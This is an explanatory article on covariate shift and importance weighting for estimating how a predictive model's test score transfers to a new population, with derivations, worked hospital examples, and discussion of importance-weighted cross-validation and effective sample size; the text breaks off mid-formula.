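# Covariate shift and importance-weighted sampling for testing how models transfer

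## What covariate shift is and why it matters for testing a model

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that a predictive model receives, while the relation between those inputs and the correct answers stays the same. It typically arises when people test a model on one population and use it on another. Populations can differ in other ways too, but covariate shift gets special attention because statisticians can correct a test score for it without collecting new labels from the second population.

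*Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure* (2026) describes a model fitted to 366 patients at one hospital to predict who would be admitted with heart failure within 30 days. Its AUC there was 0.73. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who was admitted above a random patient who was not, so 0.5 is guessing.) The same model, unchanged, had an AUC of 0.65 on 127 patients at a second hospital, though only 29 of them had an admission, so part of the drop could be chance. By itself, the 0.73 describes how well the model works on patients like those at the first hospital. Using it to predict how well the model will work at the second requires some claim about how the two groups of patients differ and what they have in common.

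### Source, target and risk

Write $x$ for an input (a patient's record, an email, an image) and $y$ for its label, the correct answer that the model $f$ tries to predict. The source distribution $p_S(x,y)$ is the one the labelled data come from. The target distribution $p_T(x,y)$ is the one on which somebody wants the model to perform well, usually that of deployment. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ scores a single prediction, for instance 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The risk is the expected loss on a stated distribution:

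$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

and likewise $R_S(f)$ for the source. An ordinary test score estimates $R_S$. The second hospital wants $R_T$.

Much of the framework comes from Masashi Sugiyama, a machine-learning researcher in Tokyo, and his co-authors. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, call the source the training distribution and the target the test distribution. Those names confuse matters when the subject is testing, since a held-out test set normally comes from the source. (Their risk also averages over all the training sets from which the model might have been learned. For a model that already exists, the fixed-model version above is the relevant one.)

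One more quantity links the two distributions. The density ratio, or importance weight, is

$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)},$$

which is above 1 for inputs more common in the target than in the source and below 1 for inputs that are rarer there. Take an invented model that errs on 5% of patients under 65 and on 20% of older ones. If 80% of source patients are under 65, the source risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. At a target hospital where only 40% are under 65, the risk is 14%, although the model is exactly as good on each kind of patient as it was before. The density ratio is 0.5 for the younger group and 3 for the older, and multiplying each source loss by its ratio before averaging turns the 8% into 14%. Had the model erred on 8% of both groups, the new mix would have made no difference. A shift in the inputs matters for a score only where the model's accuracy varies with the inputs that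 became more or less common.

Whether a model transfers also depends on the loss used to judge it. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a 2025 meta-analysis of models for intensive care, found that AUC fell only mildly on average at new sites. It also cites a 2019 sepsis-prediction challenge in which AUC also fell mildly, but scores on a measure that rewarded timely warnings were worse at the new hospital than the score for making no predictions.

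### Which part of the distribution changed

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ differs between source and target, while $p(y\mid x)$, the distribution of labels given an input, is the same in both. Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. In it, $x$ is a person's recent smoking habits and $y$ is whether that person develops lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk for someone who goes on smoking twenty cigarettes a day (setting aside passive smoking and confounders, as Storkey does).

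Label shift is a change in $p(y)$, the frequency of each label, while $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. Flu season is an example. Suppose 90% of people with flu run a fever and 10% of people without it do, all year round. When 2% of a clinic's visitors have flu, a visitor with a fever has about a 16% chance of having it. When 20% have flu, that chance rises to about 69%. So $p(y\mid x)$ changes a lot even though flu causes fever as often as before. Sugiyama and colleagues note that $p(y\mid x)$ generally changes under label shift, so a correction based only on inputs is wrong, and they propose weighting by the ratio of label frequencies instead. Label shift has other names. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) calls it "target shift", which does not refer to the target distribution, and *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang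 and colleagues, 2021) calls it "class-prior shift".

The relation $p(y\mid x)$ can also change by itself, which many authors call concept drift. A flat of a given size on a given street sells for more today than ten years ago. A pricing model trained on the old sales returns outdated prices even for familiar inputs, and no reweighting of those sales will fix that.

When a model is moved from one real setting to another, different kinds of shift tend to occur together. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of intensive-care models, reports that AUC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 in outside patient groups. It lists patient characteristics, laboratory reference ranges, coding standards and clinical workflows as possible causes. A difference in patient characteristics could be plain covariate shift, but the other three can change what a recorded value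 means, so the same $x$ may not have the same distribution of $y$. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) describes a clearer candidate for covariate shift. On a group of older trauma patients, an image-reading model's specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70%, while its sensitivity barely changed. The reviewers suspected older anatomy or poorer scans, both of which are changes in the images themselves.

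Whether covariate shift holds also depends on what $x$ contains. If the second heart-failure hospital admitted frailer patients and the model's inputs did not include frailty, two patients with the same $x$ would face different risks at the two hospitals. Adding frailty to $x$ could turn this difference into an ordinary shift in the inputs.

### Where the term comes from

"Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable. Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. In the 2009 collection, Shimodaira recalls having to explain the name at a workshop in Tokyo after the statistician Shun-ichi Amari asked why anyone used it, and concluding that it had failed to convey the context. Shimodaira also describes covariate shift there as only a special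 form of selection bias, which statisticians had long known about.

Economists know that problem best through Heckman (1979), *Sample selection bias as a specification error*. Heckman's 1977 working paper of the same title uses women's wages as its running example. Economists observe wages only for women who have jobs, and women take jobs partly because of what they could earn. A regression fitted to those women therefore picks up an extra term, the average of the unobserved influences on wages among women who work. Having children may then appear to lower wages when it only affects who works. The extra term vanishes if the unobserved influences on taking a job are independent of the unobserved influences on the wage. In that case, Heckman observes, the incomplete sample only makes the estimates less precise.

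The case that was harmless for Heckman's regression is what machine learning later called covariate shift. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, restated the problem with a variable $s$ that equals 1 when an example is included in the sample. If $s$ depends on neither $x$ nor $y$, the sample is representative. If it depends on $x$ alone, so that $P(s\mid x,y)=P(s\mid x)$, the sample differs from the population by covariate shift. If it depends on $y$ alone, the result is label shift. If it depends on both, recovering the relation between inputs and labels requires more information about what drove the selection. Zadrozny adds that, for the covariate-shift case to hold in practice, $x$ must include every variable that influenced selection. For example, a model of a treatment's side effects needs to include everything doctors considered when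 deciding whom to treat, even factors that don't directly affect the side effects.

Shimodaira studied model fitting, where the best method depends on the model family. If the family contains the true relation, unweighted fitting is best with enough data. If the family is too simple, weighting each observation by the density ratio is best. This has led to a long debate about whether weighting is worthwhile, in which Storkey maintains that a correct model of $p(y\mid x)$ needs no adjustment however the input distribution changes.

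Covariate shift matters more in testing than in training. A model may have learned $p(y\mid x)$ perfectly and still have a higher risk on the target than on the source, because the target contains more of the cases that are hard for any model. Zadrozny argued that correcting for the shift matters more in evaluation than in learning, since risk is an average over the whole input space. The 2026 paper *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* makes the same distinction, stating that an unbiased estimate of the target risk generally needs importance weights, even where finding the best predictor may not.

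### Sparse data and no data

Importance weighting doesn't help if the target contains inputs that the source lacks. Overlap is the extent to which inputs that occur in the target also occur in the source. Sugiyama and Kawanabe, in the textbook chapter *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, require the density ratio to be bounded everywhere, which implies that every region with target inputs also has source inputs. The source can include kinds of patients that never appear in the target, because they get weight zero. But if the source has no patients over 80, there are no losses for that age group to weight.

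In a footnote, Sugiyama and colleagues distinguish "extrapolation" in the narrow sense, which is prediction in regions with no source data, from the "weak" extrapolation they study, where source data are few but not absent. In their toy regression problem, source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and target inputs follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. About 98% of target inputs lie above 1.5, compared with 16% of source inputs, so roughly 24 of 150 source examples fall where nearly all of the target is. Only three or four lie above 2, where half of the target is. The density ratio peaks at about 29. A correction is possible, but it relies on a small part of the source data.

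Shai Ben-David, commenting in the 2009 collection, thought the covariate-shift assumption close to empty without some restriction on how labels can depend on inputs. In a large input space, hardly any exact input appears in both samples. Every source label could then be 1 and every target label 0 without contradicting a fixed $p(y\mid x)$, if the source covered only inputs labelled 1 and the target only inputs labelled 0. The overlap requirement excludes this example because the two distributions share no inputs. But the objection still partly holds, because the true density ratio has to be estimated, and estimating it from samples in which no input recurs requires an assumption about how it varies between similar inputs.

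### Two uses of weighting in testing

People who test models weight their data for two quite different purposes.

One purpose of such a test is to predict a model's performance on a real population from which only unlabelled inputs are available. This situation is common because a deployed model receives its inputs at once, while the labels come late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists typical delays. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's complaint or a chargeback. A subscription service learns that a customer has left only after a stretch of inactivity, and a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. In medicine the label may not exist. Zadrozny points out that doctors see a treatment's outcome only in the patients who received it, while records of untreated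 patients are easy to get. A similar problem arises with brain-computer interfaces, which turn electrical signals from the scalp into commands. The signals drift between recording sessions, so Sugiyama and colleagues used unlabelled signals from the first half of a new session to estimate the new input distribution, and kept labelled signals from the second half to check the result.

In each of these cases the tester has labelled source data, unlabelled target inputs and a model, and wants to estimate $R_T$. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) weights each labelled example by the odds that an example with its inputs would be unlabelled. Leest and colleagues tested weighting on a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will cancel. When they simulated a population change that satisfied the assumption, by oversampling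 less active users, assuming unchanged performance gave an average error of 0.12 in the estimated F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Weighting cut the error to 0.01. When they instead simulated a data fault that recorded zero activity for half of the users, weighting did worse than assuming no change (0.16 against 0.09), because many users recorded as inactive were actually active and had a low risk of cancelling.

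The other purpose is to create a shift deliberately and test how well a model, or a method for building models, handles it. The experimenter samples one labelled dataset unevenly under a known rule. Zadrozny did this with the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training sample and then testing the resulting models on everyone. This synthetic shift avoids most of the difficulties of the real case. Labels are available for both the training and test samples, the density ratio follows from the rule, and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same by construction because selection depends only on an input. The experimenter can also vary the rule and measure how the risk changes. The drawback is that the experimenter invents the rule, so a model that handles a shortage of older people in one dataset may still fail at a hospital whose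 patients differ in ways nobody thought to simulate.

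## How reweighting test losses predicts performance elsewhere

Under covariate shift, a tester can write the target risk as an average over source examples, with each loss multiplied by its density ratio. The derivation is short, and it uses each of the framework's two assumptions exactly once. It starts from the definition of the target risk, with the target distribution split into inputs and labels:

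$$R_T(f)=\iint \ell(f(x),y)\,p_T(y\mid x)\,p_T(x)\,dy\,dx.$$

Because $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both populations, $p_S(y\mid x)$ can replace $p_T(y\mid x)$. This is the step that uses the unchanged relation between inputs and labels:

$$R_T(f)=\iint \ell(f(x),y)\,p_S(y\mid x)\,p_T(x)\,dy\,dx.$$

Multiplying and dividing by $p_S(x)$ then gives

$$R_T(f)=\iint \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\,p_S(y\mid x)\,p_S(x)\,dy\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_S}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

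The division is where overlap comes in, since it requires $p_S(x)>0$ wherever there are target inputs.

With $n$ labelled source examples that played no part in training the model, the estimate is

$$\hat R_T=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The reweighted test loss uses no target labels and needs only predictions from the model. If the weights are exact, it is an unbiased estimate of the target risk, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals that risk.

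The first assumption concerns the whole distribution of labels for a given input, and a matching average is not enough. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, make this point about squared error. Suppose patients with the same record have the same average blood pressure at two hospitals, but individual readings scatter more at the second. A model's squared error is then larger there for every kind of patient, and weighting by inputs won't correct for it. (For yes/no labels the problem doesn't arise, since the average fixes the whole distribution.)

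### A worked example

Take again the invented model that errs on 5% of patients under 65 and on 20% of older ones, with a source in which 80% of patients are under 65. The target hospital now has an even older population, with only 30% under 65. The weights are 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for younger patients and 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 for older ones. In a test set of 1,000 source patients with exactly the expected number of errors, the calculation goes like this:

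| Age group | Source share | Target share | Weight | Errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 40 of 800 | 15 |
| 65 and over | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 40 of 200 | 140 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 80 (8%) | 155 (15.5%) |

The predicted error rises from 8% to 15.5%, which is what the target mix gives directly: 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20%.

Most of that prediction comes from the 200 older patients. If ordinary chance variation had led the model to make 46 errors on them instead of 40, the unweighted score would have risen from 8% to 8.6%, and the weighted score from 15.5% to 17.6%. Weighting effectively reduces the number of test examples below 1,000.

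If the first assumption is false, the weighted estimate can be wrong. Suppose, in the same example, that the older patients at the target hospital are frailer than those at the source, and the model errs on 30% of them. The true risk is then 22.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 15.5%. No amount of unlabelled data on the patients' ages would reveal the difference.

*Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* uses importance weighting to evaluate 12 models that help hospital doctors choose antibiotics. The developers had labels for only some admissions, but a deployed model would be used on all of them. They trained a separate model to predict the probability that an admission would have a label, and weighted each labelled admission by the inverse of that probability. Because the target is all admissions, labelled or not, this inverse is proportional to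 the density ratio. The developers used the weights to estimate sensitivity and specificity, each a ratio of two averages. Sensitivity, for example, is the weighted count of positive cases that the model detects divided by the weighted count of all positive cases.

### Weights in training and in validation

Sugiyama and colleagues wanted to choose between models as well as score them. Ordinary training picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the source data, whereas importance-weighted training minimises the average of $w(x)$ times the loss. Shimodaira found this second method best, given enough data, for model families too simple to contain the true relation. But a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the fit, in which case a different sample would produce quite a different model.

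Sugiyama and colleagues therefore consider a compromise, in which training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)^{\lambda}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ flattens the weights. At 0 it gives ordinary training, and at 1 fully weighted training. In the hospital example, full weights make an older patient count 9.3 times as much as a younger one, and $\lambda=0.5$ reduces this to about 3.1. (They also mention keeping the full weights and adding a penalty on complicated models.)

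Somebody now has to choose $\lambda$ without target labels. The usual tool is cross-validation. The data are in $k$ parts, the modeller trains on all parts but one, measures the loss on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has had its turn. The average of those losses estimates the source risk, so under covariate shift ordinary cross-validation favours whichever $\lambda$ is best for the source. Importance-weighted cross-validation (IWCV) multiplies each held-out loss by its density ratio:

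$$\hat R_{\mathrm{IWCV}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\frac1{|T_j|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T_j}w(x)\,\ell(f_j(x),y),$$

where $T_j$ is the $j$-th part and $f_j$ is the model trained without it. The validation loss always uses the full ratio, whatever exponent the training used.

Sugiyama and colleagues proved that the leave-one-out version, in which each part is a single example, is almost unbiased. The proof applies the identity above to one example at a time. The model $f_j$ comes from the other $n-1$ examples, so it is independent of $(x_j,y_j)$. Hold $f_j$ fixed and average over the left-out example. By the identity,

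$$\mathbb{E}_{(x_j,y_j)\sim p_S}\big[w(x_j)\,\ell(f_j(x_j),y_j)\big]=R_T(f_j).$$

Averaging over the other $n-1$ examples gives the expected target risk of a model trained on $n-1$ source examples. Every left-out example gives the same value, so their mean does too. The estimate is only "almost" unbiased because each model trains on $n-1$ examples instead of all $n$. With fewer, larger parts, each model trains on less data and the bias may be larger.

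The proof doesn't depend on the form of the loss, the type of model or how it was trained, so the result covers misclassification rates and neural networks as well as squared error and straight lines. Earlier methods for choosing models under covariate shift worked only for regression. The proof does assume that the density ratio is finite and known exactly, and it concerns only the average of the estimate over repeated samples. Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased estimate can vary enough from sample to sample to lead to the wrong choice of model.

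### How strong the evidence is

Their first experiment used the toy regression problem, with few source inputs in the target region. They fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from a curve, tried eleven values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and repeated this 1,000 times. Choosing $\lambda$ with the target labels, which nobody would have in practice, gave a mean squared error of 0.069 on the target. Choosing it by IWCV gave 0.077, and by ordinary cross-validation 0.356. Label noise accounts for about 0.0625 of each figure, so IWCV came close to the best possible result. Ordinary cross-validation failed because an unweighted line fits the source best but is badly off in the target region.

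The second experiment was a classification problem with two-dimensional inputs and 500 source examples. The misclassification rates were 0.090 with the best $\lambda$, 0.108 with IWCV and 0.132 with ordinary cross-validation. IWCV closed a little over half of the gap between ordinary cross-validation and the best $\lambda$, compared with 97% in the regression experiment. In both experiments, its results varied two to three times as much between runs as those of the best $\lambda$. When Sugiyama and colleagues replaced the known densities with estimates from samples, the errors grew only slightly, though density estimation is easy with one or two inputs.

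The test on real data used 14 brain-computer interface datasets from five people. Each dataset had 280 labelled examples from one recording session and between 30 and 126 test examples from a later one. With $\lambda$ chosen by IWCV, the weighted classifier beat the standard unweighted one ($\lambda=0$) on five datasets, lost on one and tied on eight. IWCV beat ordinary cross-validation on three datasets and tied on eleven.

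This is weak evidence. If IWCV and the unweighted classifier were equally likely to win on each of the six datasets where they differed, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. A split as uneven as IWCV's 3 to 0 record against ordinary cross-validation would occur 25% of the time. Three of the five wins over the unweighted classifier came from the same person, so they aren't independent. The largest gain, from 22.5% to 17.5% error, was on a test set of 30 examples. The three wins over ordinary cross-validation were by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on test sets of 112, a difference of one or two examples. For a given person, weighting tended to help more in the sessions whose inputs had shifted further, which is somewhat more persuasive evidence.

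Choosing $\lambda$ is also easier than predicting a score. If the error estimate is too low by the same amount for every candidate, the right candidate still has the lowest estimate, but someone who wants to know the error rate at a new hospital would be misled. In the toy experiments, the IWCV estimate, averaged over the runs, was close to the true target error at each $\lambda$, while the ordinary estimate was far off. The results reported for the brain-computer experiment show only which classifier did better.

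Later work dealt with the variability. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, showed that the weighted estimate can have a skewed distribution in small samples, so a typical sample's estimate falls to one side of the true risk even though the average is right. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the variance with a control variate, a second quantity that rises and falls with the estimate and has a known average. The weights are a natural candidate, since their average over the source is 1. When the control variate is above its known average in a sample, the method lowers the estimate accordingly. This led to better choices of model settings than plain IWCV.

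Importance-weighted cross-validation (IWCV) remains the standard way to get unbiased validation under covariate shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites it for this purpose but tunes every method on source data alone, on the grounds that practitioners have to do so before deployment. IWCV needs at least a sample of target inputs, which may not exist before deployment.

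### Whether a good model makes the weights unnecessary

Storkey's objection that a correct model of $p(y\mid x)$ needs no weights is largely right about training, but it doesn't apply to testing, because a test score also depends on how many hard cases the target contains.

A simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues separates the two issues. Their outcome follows a quadratic curve in a single input $x$ between 0 and 10, plus noise with a standard deviation equal to $x$. Larger values of $x$ are more common in the target. They fitted both a quadratic model, which contains the true relation, and a straight line, which doesn't, each with and without weights. Then they estimated each model's mean squared error on the target from source test data, again with and without weights. These are averages over 10,000 runs:

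| Model | Training | True target error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (correct) | Unweighted | 45.8 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Quadratic (correct) | Weighted | 46.2 | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| Straight line | Unweighted | 66.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| Straight line | Weighted | 58.0 | 43.6 | 57.9 |

Weighted training slightly harmed the correct model and clearly helped the straight line. All four models needed weights in testing. The correct model's error on the target was twice its unweighted test error, and nearly all of its target error was noise that no model could have predicted. The simulation was favourable to weighting because the model that estimated the weights had the right form and the figures are averages over many runs.

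If a model's expected loss varies with an input, such as age in the hospital example, Steingrimsson and colleagues call that input a "prediction error modifier". They add that the weights can depend on inputs the model doesn't use. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both populations only when $x$ includes frailty, a tester can add frailty to the weights without changing the model.

However, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, point out that an input with no bearing on the labels still changes the weights if its distribution differs between source and target. If the older hospital also had more left-handed patients, exact weighting would count left-handers more heavily, which could make the weighted loss more variable without correcting anything. Their method first learns a small set of features that predict the labels, then weights by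 the shift in those features alone. Across six datasets, it had the highest mean accuracy of the four variants they compared. But the learned features may omit something relevant, and then the relation between features and labels can differ between the populations.

In *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Flemish pupils' financial literacy scores and used it to predict scores in Wallonia, where nobody had measured them. Weighted and unweighted training gave predictions of almost the same quality, which they take as a sign that covariate shift was limited. They also note that knowing the relation between inputs and scores is enough to predict an individual pupil's score, but that weights matter for averages over the target population. Their main accuracy figure, about 73% of the variation in scores explained,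 is such an average, but it comes from unweighted cross-validation and so describes accuracy in Flanders.

The dispute over weighting in training is about how often a model family contains the true relationship between inputs and outputs. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, for a broad range of parametric models that contain it, ordinary unweighted fitting is within a constant factor of the best possible method, even when the density ratio is unbounded. They argue that today's large models are flexible enough to come close to this condition. For families that don't contain the true relationship, they found that weighted fitting is the best method in certain worst cases.

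In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) are more doubtful that flexibility is enough. A family of smooth curves can be very flexible and still not contain a relation with a sudden jump. They studied kernel ridge regression, which can fit very flexible curves, and proved that as the amount of data grows, it converges to the best approximation under the weighting used in training. Without weights, that is the best approximation for the source. If the family contains the true relation, all weightings lead to the same answer, which agrees with Ge and colleagues' result.

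### Weighted training of neural networks

Importance weights on training examples can lose their effect in neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either animal. Early in training, networks labelled a larger share of images "dog" when dogs had more weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share had no clear connection to the weights. By then the networks classified every training image correctly, so weighting some errors more heavily than others had little effect. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

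Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained this fading theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights help at first. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the common digits first and began to separate the two rare ones only around step 183. With weights, it had improved on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training reach the same solution, and weights proportional to the inverse square root of class frequency ($\lambda=0.5$) make the network learn all the distinctions at about the same speed.

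These experiments weighted examples by their labels, which corrects for label shift, so they are only indirect evidence about covariate shift. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) tried to test covariate shift directly by merging cats and dogs into "animals" and cars and trucks into "vehicles", then changing the mix within each group between training and testing. With or without weighting, the networks were right about 50.3% of the time, close to chance for two classes, so the result can't show whether weighting helps.

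None of this affects weights in a test. They multiply a fixed model's losses on held-out examples, so there is no training during which their effect could fade.

Training weights still work when only part of a network is retrained on new data, but the density ratio is often not the best choice. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies retraining only the last layer. If one of two classes makes up 20% of the data, its usual weight is 4, the ratio of the class frequencies. The paper's formula gives 7 when the layer has one input feature for every five examples. With more than two features for every five examples, no weight makes the two classes' error rates equal.

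Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, come to the opposite conclusion, that the usual weights tend to be too large. The goals differ: Stromberg and colleagues want to minimise the error on whichever class does worse, while Holstege and colleagues' formula minimises the average loss on the target. They analysed a linear regression on two groups whose outcomes differ by a constant amount, with a model that isn't told which group an example belongs to. The share of total weight that the second group should receive in training is approximately

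$$p^*=\frac{p_T+\eta\,p_S}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,\Delta^2\,p_S(1-p_S)},$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are that group's shares of the source and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $d$ the number of features, $n$ the number of training examples and $\Delta$ the difference between the groups. With the hospital shares of 20% and 70%, 15 features, 100 examples and a difference as large as the noise's standard deviation, $\eta$ is 1 and the best share is 45%. An older patient should then have a weight of 2.25 in training instead of 3.5. With 10,000 examples the best share is 69.5%, almost the full correction.

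Holstege and colleagues then tuned the training weights for five existing methods on three image and text datasets. Tuning produced a statistically significant improvement in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, at a lenient 10% threshold. For the methods that aim at average performance on the target, they chose the training weights by the loss on held-out source examples, still weighting that loss by the exact density ratio.

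## How many examples still count after weighting

If the tester knows the density ratio exactly, the reweighted test loss is unbiased. The loss on any one test set can still be far from the target risk, and unequal weights usually make this more likely. The typical error depends on how unequal the weights are and on which inputs the model gets wrong.

### The variance of a weighted score

Write $\ell$ for the loss on one example. The weighted score averages $n$ independent terms $w(x)\,\ell$, each with mean $R_T$, so its variance is

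$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_T)=\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)^2\ell^2\big]-R_T^2\Big).$$

Because the weight is squared, a few heavily weighted examples can account for most of the variance. In the hospital example, with weights of 0.375 and 3.5 and error rates of 5% and 20%, the expectation in the formula is 0.8 × 0.375² × 0.05 + 0.2 × 3.5² × 0.20 ≈ 0.496, of which the older fifth of the sample contributes 0.49. With 1,000 source patients, the standard error of the 15.5% estimate is 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 labelled patients from the target hospital, the standard error would be 1.1 points, and about 280 would be enough to match the precision of the weighted estimate.

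### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Many testers divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\tilde R_T=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

This self-normalised estimate doesn't change if every weight doubles, so the tester needs to know the density ratio only up to a constant factor. It also stays within the range of the losses, while the plain average can fall outside it. Suppose the 1,000 source patients happened to include 220 older ones instead of 200. The weights would add up to 1,062.5, and a model that was wrong about every patient would have a plain weighted error rate of 106%. For the example model, with its usual error rates in each group, the plain average would be 16.9% and the self-normalised one 15.9%, which is closer to the true 15.5%.

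The price is a small bias, because the estimate is now a ratio of two random quantities. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, note that this bias typically shrinks like $1/n$. Its square shrinks like $1/n^2$, faster than the variance, so it matters mainly in small samples. For large $n$ the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde R_T)\approx\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)^2(\ell-R_T)^2\big].$$

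In the hospital example this gives a standard error of 2.0 points, about what a sample of 325 target patients would give. Self-normalising doesn't always help, though. If the model erred on 20% of younger patients and 5% of older ones, the plain average would be slightly more precise, with a standard error of 1.17 points against 1.19.

### Effective sample size

The variance formula contains the loss, so the answer differs from model to model. Suppose that, across the target, the size of the weight has nothing to do with the squared deviation $(\ell-R_T)^2$. An average of $w^2(\ldots)$ over the source equals an average of $w(\ldots)$ over the target, so the expectation splits:

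$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[w^2(\ell-R_T)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_T\big[w(\ell-R_T)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_T[w]\,\mathrm{Var}_T(\ell)=\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\,\mathrm{Var}_T(\ell).$$

The variance is then $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ times what $n$ labelled target examples would give, which makes the sample worth $n/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ of them. The effective sample size estimates this number from the weights:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=n\cdot\frac{\big(\frac1n\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\frac1n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

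As the sample grows, the average weight tends to 1 and the average squared weight to $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, so the share $n_{\mathrm{eff}}/n$ tends to $1/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove this for finite $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*. For the hospitals, $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ = 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² ≈ 2.56, so 1,000 source patients give an effective sample size of about 390.

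The effective sample size of 390 is higher than the 325 from the full formula because this model's errors are concentrated among the heavily weighted patients. If the two error rates were swapped, the same weights would still give 390, but the self-normalised score would be as precise as one from about 610 target patients. Elvira and colleagues trace the effective sample size formula to a 1992 technical report by Kong. They argue that its derivation involves too many assumptions and approximations for the result to be even a reasonable approximation. One consequence is that the formula ignores the quantity being estimated.

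They also point out that $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ always lies between 1 and $n$, while the number of target examples a weighted sample is really worth can fall outside that range. They consider the upper limit the formula's most harmful flaw, because it means $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ can never show that weighting has made a score more precise. Suppose 70% of patients in the source and 20% in the target are older, and a model errs only on older patients, 20% of the time. A source sample then contains far more errors than a target sample of the same size. For 1,000 source patients, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is about 460, but the plain weighted average is as precise as an ordinary score on about 3,900 target patients. At the other extreme, a weighted score can have infinite variance, which makes the sample worth zero target examples, yet $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is still at least 1. It is best read as a description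 of the weights the tester used, which may be wrong if the tester estimated them badly.

### What extra inputs cost

Small shifts in many inputs add up to a large one. Let the source be a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of $d$ independent coordinates, and let the target be the same distribution with its mean moved by 0.5 in every coordinate. In any one coordinate this is a modest shift, and the two bell curves have about 80% of their area in common. The density ratio is a product with one factor per coordinate,

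$$w(x)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}\exp\!\Big(\frac{x_j}{2}-\frac18\Big),$$

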